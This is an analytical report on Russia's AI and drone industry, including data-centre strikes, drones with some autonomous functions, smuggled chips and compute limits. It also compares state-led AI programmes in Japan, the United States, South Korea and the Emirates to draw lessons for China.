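In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centres. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* dates the attacks to 8, 9 and 11 October. Two of the sites stopped working, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), and Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Drones also hit Sberbank. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the damaged sites had about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity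 and that full repairs could take six months. Yandex recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

### Drones that choose their targets

Russia's military record is much stronger. Jamming is constant over the front in Ukraine, so a drone that can do more by itself is more likely to reach its target. Some drones navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Others recognise vehicles and people. Many can follow a target through the last part of an attack after the radio link has failed, but they are not fully autonomous, because an operator chooses the target.

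CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used such a drone in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and make decisions, but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. V2Us have also flown in groups, apparently using visual markings to keep track of one another.

A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be the clearest case. According to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), a drone with no connection to its operator selected its own targets and killed three civilians.

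Kontur disagrees, saying in its October study that no fully autonomous Russian drone is known and listing V2U among those with some autonomous functions. It also says nobody has recorded Russian forces using a true drone swarm. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as full autonomy. The missing radio equipment is good evidence that nobody could confirm or cancel a V2U attack in flight. It doesn't show that the software can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a reason to doubt that it can.

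### From the garage to the factory

Officials did not plan most of these successes. According to CSIS, Molniya, a cheap attack drone, began with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level. The state paid to standardise and mass-produce it only after soldiers had tried it at the front. This process is much closer to the American practice of drawing firms into research with the prospect of a production order than to the Soviet decision to copy IBM, in which ministries chose one design for everyone. It differs from the American practice in that the test comes in combat.

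Private drone schools move faster than state training centres. They change their courses as soon as new equipment appears and let pilots test it thoroughly, so engineers quickly hear what went wrong.

Combat also produces data that developers couldn't easily get otherwise, such as images of camouflaged vehicles in smoke, mud or snow. Engineers can see where the software made a mistake, retrain it and load a new version. But CSIS finds that the companies that use AI best are those that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have larger and more varied data than purely military firms. Similarly, Chinese facial-recognition companies made more commercial products after working for the police. The Russian evidence consists of case studies, so it can't show how much of the companies' progress came from the data.

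Kontur counts 34 developers of AI for drones, ground robots and other weapons. Moscow's targets for 2030 include 130,000 large drones a year and a million drone specialists, which are ambitious for a country already short of workers.

### American parts in Russian drones

The drones depend heavily on foreign electronics. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies based in the United States. American companies supplied 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all parts. Kontur examined 174 components from three kinds of drone and found that 69% were American, but that 67% of the supplies had passed through China. The studies are consistent, because a part designed in California can reach Russia through a Chinese trader.

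Kontur estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips have entered Russia since 2022, from more than 6,000 companies. Drone makers can get chips despite the collapse in server imports because they need different hardware from AI laboratories. Ukraine's military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, in a V2U drone. A smuggler can fit hundreds of these computers in a crate, while a training cluster takes thousands of large, expensive servers that few companies sell and Nvidia can track.

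Sanctioned electronics smuggled into Russia cost buyers about twice as much as before the war, and the newest parts arrive late. Western governments could do more to stop the smuggling, since 38 of the 106 organisations in Kontur's study were under no sanctions.

### Why good drones don't lead to frontier models

Training a drone to recognise vehicles takes very little computing power. Suppose its software needs 80 billion calculations to examine one picture, which is typical of a mid-sized recognition program. Training on a picture takes about three times as many. A developer with a million pictures might go through them 100 times:

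80 billion × 3 × 1 million × 100 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish the training run in about 17 hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, roughly 170,000 times as many. A country can therefore be very good at drone software with a few dozen smuggled servers and still be unable to train a frontier model.

Drone engineers also need different skills from frontier developers. They have to shrink a program to fit on a small, cheap computer, whereas frontier developers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Battlefield video helps train a drone to find tanks but is of little use for training a language model on law or programming. An army can also accept many misses from cheap drones, while a company that relies on AI to write its software needs far fewer errors.

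Military demand has sometimes created a civilian industry. It did so with the American laser, whose makers eventually found large civilian markets and could buy whatever equipment they needed. Russian drone software may well spread to farming, pipeline inspection and policing, where machines also have to recognise things. But general-purpose models would need much more capital and many more chips, which drone sales don't provide.

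Drone units use larger models for some tasks, but Russian developers mostly make these by adapting American, French and Chinese open-weight models. This strategy fits Putin's revised view that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority. As long as others keep publishing good models, Russia can gain a lot militarily without training its own.

### What is holding Russia back

Yandex's history suggests that events since 2022 did much of the damage to Russian AI development. In June of that year, the company published YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters, which it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips bought before the invasion. OpenAI had built a larger model two years earlier, so Russia was already behind, but YaLM was one of the largest models anyone could download. Four years later, Yandex uses Qwen as the starting point for its models.

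Qwen's quality is part of the reason, since training from scratch makes less sense when a good model is free. But the invasion also brought sanctions, emigration and war spending within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Bendett (2022) warned in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* that sanctions and the loss of specialists could hurt Russian AI for years. In *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος*, Νιάκα (2026) still names both, along with military spending, as the main obstacles.

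Sanctions are probably the largest cause of Russia's lag in large AI models, because talent cannot make up for the missing chips. They have held back drones less, because drone makers have found ways around them.

War spending takes money and workers from the rest of the economy. It also contributed to the inflation that led Russia's central bank to keep its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. At that rate, a company that borrows 100 roubles for a data centre would owe about 259 after five years (100 × 1.21⁵) if it repays nothing until then, and its chips would be nearly worthless. Start-ups, unlike Sberbank's laboratory, have no parent bank to lend to them.

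More than 100,000 technology workers have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House. The number who worked on AI is unknown, and it may matter more than the total, because a small team can train a leading model. Dubow traces the problem to 2014, when the annexation of Crimea isolated Russian researchers from foreign colleagues just as modern AI was taking off.

Censorship is a smaller obstacle. Filtering political answers did little harm to DeepSeek's performance in mathematics or programming, and it should do about as little to GigaChat's. Censorship may do more harm by giving educated people another reason to leave Russia. The damage to data centres was serious but temporary, and it came too late to explain a lag that had built up over years.

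The effect of state ownership is the hardest to judge. State-controlled Sberbank built the only major Russian model that doesn't start from Qwen, while its private rivals took the cheaper route of adapting Qwen. Sberbank's access to capital and its political mission probably helped. But what happened to Tinkov gives founders a reason to build their companies abroad.

### If sanctions ended

Chips would be the easiest shortage to fix. If Russian companies spent $2.5 billion on AI hardware in a year, half of it on Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each and the rest on servers and networks, they would get about 31,000 chips, with the computing power of roughly 110,000 H100s. That is somewhat more than Huawei has at Horinger and would be enough to train models like those of a mid-sized Chinese developer, but it is only about a tenth of Colossus 2, a single American site.

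If sanctions ended, most of the other problems would remain. New power stations and grid connections would still take years. Without a lasting peace, war spending and attacks on data centres would continue. Some emigrants might return for good jobs, but cheaper chips would not be enough to bring back those who left because they feared prison or conscription. Russian courts would be no better at protecting successful companies from powerful rivals, so investors would remain wary.

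The end of sanctions could even hurt Sberbank. GigaChat and YandexGPT filled a gap left when Russians lost easy access to ChatGPT and Western cloud services. If American companies came back, Russian customers would have better models to choose from, and domestic developers would lose part of their protected market. Putin could keep foreign models out of government offices and banks, but that would deny those users the best tools.

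## State-led AI programmes in Japan, South Korea and the Emirates

China and Russia both have authoritarian governments and face American chip controls, so comparing them with each other can't show which handicap does more harm to a state-directed AI industry. Other governments have tried to direct AI with one of these handicaps or neither. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy with good access to chips, as South Korea is today. The United Arab Emirates has unelected rulers, plenty of money and, since July 2026, permission to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

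### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer project. Engineers distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but MITI wanted the next generation to be able to reason. According to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), a planning committee had met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. The committee concluded that Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones and that the country should now take the risk of leading.

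The committee chose logic programming as the foundation. Programmers usually tell a computer what to do step by step, but in logic programming they write down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Aiko is Ben's mother, that Ben is Chika's father and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out that Aiko is Chika's grandmother. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. Workstations of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the committee wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion.

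The researchers started with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe. Prolog tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. This backtracking is awkward on a parallel machine, where hundreds of processors may have to undo work that others have already used. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the designers therefore left it out. The project's new language, KL1, commits to the first rule whose opening condition holds. That made the parallel machines practical, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

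### A consortium on public money

MITI and the computer manufacturers set up a research institute, ICOT, for the Fifth Generation project, and companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent it researchers for about three years each. MITI paid the entire research budget, about 54 billion yen over 11 years. A June 1992 New York Times story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, put the cost at $400 million. In its most expensive year, the project cost 7.2 billion yen, while the Japanese electronics industry was spending about 300 times as much on its own research.

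Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that lending staff was a good way to bring researchers together in a country where people rarely changed employers. It also helped spread knowledge when the researchers returned to their companies. But because MITI paid for the research, a company that had invested in ICOT and lent it a few engineers lost fairly little by ignoring the results.

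The hardware for Japan's Fifth Generation project reached 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, call the parallel programming system excellent. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the manufacturers lost interest in machines that ran an unfamiliar language and had no obvious customers. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced the project's choice of language, blamed the artificial setting and thought that people who needed an application should have developed it where they needed it.

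Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren observed that commercial processors already ran Prolog as well as the workstations ICOT had built for that job. According to Kahaner's summary, the speed of ICOT's own processors quadrupled every three years. If ordinary computers improved at that rate, a specialised machine that started out ten times faster would lose its lead in five years, less than half the project's life.

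### Whether the plan was too rigid

Warren thought MITI had run basic research like industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware deliveries fixed in advance, which made it hard to change direction. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says researchers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before. Both accounts can be right. ICOT changed its programming language when Prolog proved unsuitable, but it never reconsidered logic programming itself or stopped designing its own machines, and those decisions lost it the market.

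Some Japanese economists reject the charge of failure. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that MITI never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and was paying for basic research that anyone could use. The committee's early papers partly support them. As basic research, the project was fairly cheap, and it trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. But MITI also set a speed target for a prototype, which strongly suggests it was interested in products. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, an evaluation from the American laboratory Argonne, Stevens says outsiders could not tell whether they were judging basic research or product development. Stevens also warned that government-backed consortia may be unable to "read the market", especially over the long term, and recommended that such projects be short.

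### Strategic Computing

The Japanese announcement alarmed Washington. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts its cost at an extra $1 billion over ten years. DARPA worked through contracts with universities and companies, as was usual in America, and had no central institute like ICOT. It tied the research to three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

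DARPA missed its main goals too. The defence contractor Martin Marietta built the vehicle, which followed a road at walking pace in 1985, but DARPA dropped it a few years later without getting a scout the army could use. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced good technology in several fields but never machine intelligence, and that DARPA could not integrate the separate projects. Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers with DARPA's support, went bankrupt in 1994.

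Contracting did not keep the United States from making the same mistake as Japan, because both governments expected machines to become intelligent by applying large numbers of rules written by people. This was the prevailing view among AI researchers in the early 1980s, so a contractor was as likely to hold it as a ministry. Both programmes were right that parallel computing would matter, and every large AI model now depends on it, but they were about two decades too early and had a different kind of program in mind.

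The contracts did make a small difference. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving test van, funded mainly by DARPA, and in 1989 a student there, Dean Pomerleau, taught a small neural network to steer it by watching a human driver. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, and modern AI grew out of them. A university with its own research agenda could try the unfashionable method alongside the official one, which would have been much harder in a single institute committed to logic programming. But one project is weak evidence, and DARPA did not build a frontier industry on it.

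### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has tried to avoid choosing a technical path by having teams compete. In June 2025, its science ministry launched a competition to build a national foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams started. The ministry eliminates a team about every six months and lends more chips to those that remain.

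Teams must build their own models. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because its entry contained a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry also eliminated the games company NC AI in that round, and then added a start-up, Motif Technologies. A rule like this would disqualify most of Russia's leading models. The rule makes the winner's independence credible, but it also forces teams to use scarce computing power to train components they could download. Naver's consortium still won a separate state contract in September for a cybersecurity model, according to Yonhap's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

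In August the ministry cut Motif from the national AI model project and kept the teams led by LG's AI laboratory, the mobile operator SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Motif protested because its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

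The scoring explains how Motif could lose. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, records the vice-minister's account of it:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The Artificial Analysis index provided 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If officials converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth 4 points out of 100. Expert and user opinions could put a team as many as 7.4 points behind a rival. The ministry said Motif had proved its technical quality but did less well on usefulness. It also asked Artificial Analysis whether anyone had trained specifically for the tests, and the company found no evidence.

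Usefulness is an odd reason to drop the strongest performer from a contest to reach 95% of the frontier, though it is reasonable to reward if the aim is to get AI into offices and hospitals. The South Korean target is roughly where China already is. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in October with a score of 55, which is 95% of the leader's. If their scores are comparable with those in the October ranking, Motif had reached 81% of the leader's score and LG 53%.

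### Changing course after a year

The ministry now doubts its own design, and in September it was considering whether to hold the final evaluation at all. A week later it announced a second, larger programme to compete with the best Chinese open models. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in exchange for shares, and participating companies must match it (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Of the state's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings and running costs.

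The original contest offers far less. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia chips for six months, which would cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. If these are B200s, a team could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in about seven weeks. A team can learn how to build a large model with this allocation, but it has too few chips to catch up with companies that have hundreds of times as many.

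The contest should produce two finalists in February 2027, and the frontier programme should start in March. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that nobody is sure how the contest and the programme will divide the work. Companies have spent a year competing for a prize that may no longer be the important one. Even so, the ministry noticed within 15 months that its plan was too small, whereas MITI kept to logic programming for 11 years. The ministry can also make companies share the cost this time, which would give them a reason to use what they build.

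South Korea probably lags because it started late, has a home market of only about 52 million people and has too little money. Authoritarian rule is not a cause, and chip controls explain very little of the lag. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei can't get, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips.

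### The Emirates and their chips

The Emirati state works through companies and funds close to the ruling family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs G42, the main AI company. G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded the investment fund MGX in 2024, and it has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) uses the term "State-Corporate Fusion" for systems in which a government acts through investment funds and state-owned companies, and it includes China in this group. It notes that such companies can form partnerships abroad and hire people whom a ministry could not. The Emirates have depended on both because they have only about 11 million people, most of them foreigners.

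Public research institutes build most of the country's models. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models in the world. Researchers estimate the calculations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses on each token by the number of tokens, and then by six:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

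DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Fifteen months before DeepSeek, an Emirati institute used slightly more computing power to train a clearly weaker model. Better methods explain much of the difference, since they usually cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year, or to about a quarter over fifteen months. But DeepSeek developed those methods, and the Emirates achieved nothing similar with their early lead in chips. K2 Think, a reasoning model that Abu Dhabi's AI university released in 2025, was built on Qwen, as Yandex's assistant is.

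The UAE now also aims to host AI for others, a larger ambition. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on a campus that should eventually reach five gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, and OpenAI will be a main user. If each B300 chip and its share of the equipment draw about 2 kilowatts, those 200 megawatts could run 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about three times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

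The Emirati programme depends on Washington's permission to import advanced chips. The US required licences for these exports from 2023, partly because of G42's links to China, and G42 promised to remove its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for the Emirati government and for approved companies, including G42. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the official notice cited Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Washington could therefore withdraw this access if relations worsened.

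According to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, the permission requires G42 to become an American company within nine months. Critics worry that G42 could still rent computing power to Chinese customers, although the November rule on remote access now requires a licence for that. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that the head of Core42, G42's cloud business, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the change would make AI more secure. If G42 becomes American, the Emirates will have obtained their chips by placing their national champion under American law. They would still rely on one supplier, which Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, identifies as a danger in itself.

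### Money, flexibility and chips compared

| Programme | Public money | Freedom to change course | Source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Fifth Generation | About $400m over 11 years | Changed its language but kept to logic programming | Designed its own |
| US, Strategic Computing | About $1bn over 10 years | Could end contracts, and did | American companies |
| South Korea | About $90m for the current round; $3.5bn planned | Reviews teams every few months and is redesigning the programme | Nvidia, with few limits |
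| Emirates | No published total; state funds invest billions | Rulers can redirect companies quickly, but need American approval | Nvidia, with American permission |

Japan's record shows that state direction can miss a market even in a democracy that isn't under sanctions. DARPA used contracts instead of a central institute and also missed the goals it set for its programme, so the way MITI organised the work was not the whole problem in Japan. South Korea is a rich democracy with independent courts and plenty of chips, but its models are still well behind China's, so authoritarian rule can't be a decisive handicap.

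The Emirates come closest to a test of how authoritarian rule alone affects AI development, and they have not built a leading model. This weakens the idea that chips are all an authoritarian state lacks. But it doesn't show that authoritarian rule is the obstacle, because the Emirates have few engineers of their own, and investing in American developers may be a better use of their money than competing with them.

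### What carries over to China

Three causes (state direction, authoritarian rule and chip controls) can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. The United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates cover four of them. No democracy has run a state-led AI programme under chip sanctions, for example, so nobody can observe how sanctions would affect one. The countries also differ enormously in size, and a programme too small to succeed is weak evidence of how a much larger one would do. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion is about 15% of what DeepSeek alone raised in five months of 2026.

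The causes of ICOT's failure in Japan are more useful for judging China than the failure itself. ICOT fixed a technical path early, and its machines had no customers who could show that the path was wrong. China has mostly avoided this with models, where dozens of companies try different designs and sell them to the public. It has been less careful with chips. By steering state-funded data centres towards Chinese hardware, Beijing gives Huawei the buyers that ICOT lacked, but those buyers have little choice, so their purchases are weak evidence that the chips are good. Huawei's position is more excusable than ICOT's, since Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips in any case.

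South Korea's frontier programme could provide a more recent comparison. Its 10,000 Rubin chips should have the computing power of at least 35,000 H100s, within the range that a mid-sized Chinese developer might use, and its companies will face neither export controls nor Chinese-style political censorship. If they spend the money well and still finish far behind Moonshot or DeepSeek, China's advantage probably lies in its number of engineers and competing firms. If they catch up within a year or two, then South Korea lacked mostly money and chips, and export controls are probably slowing Chinese developers considerably.
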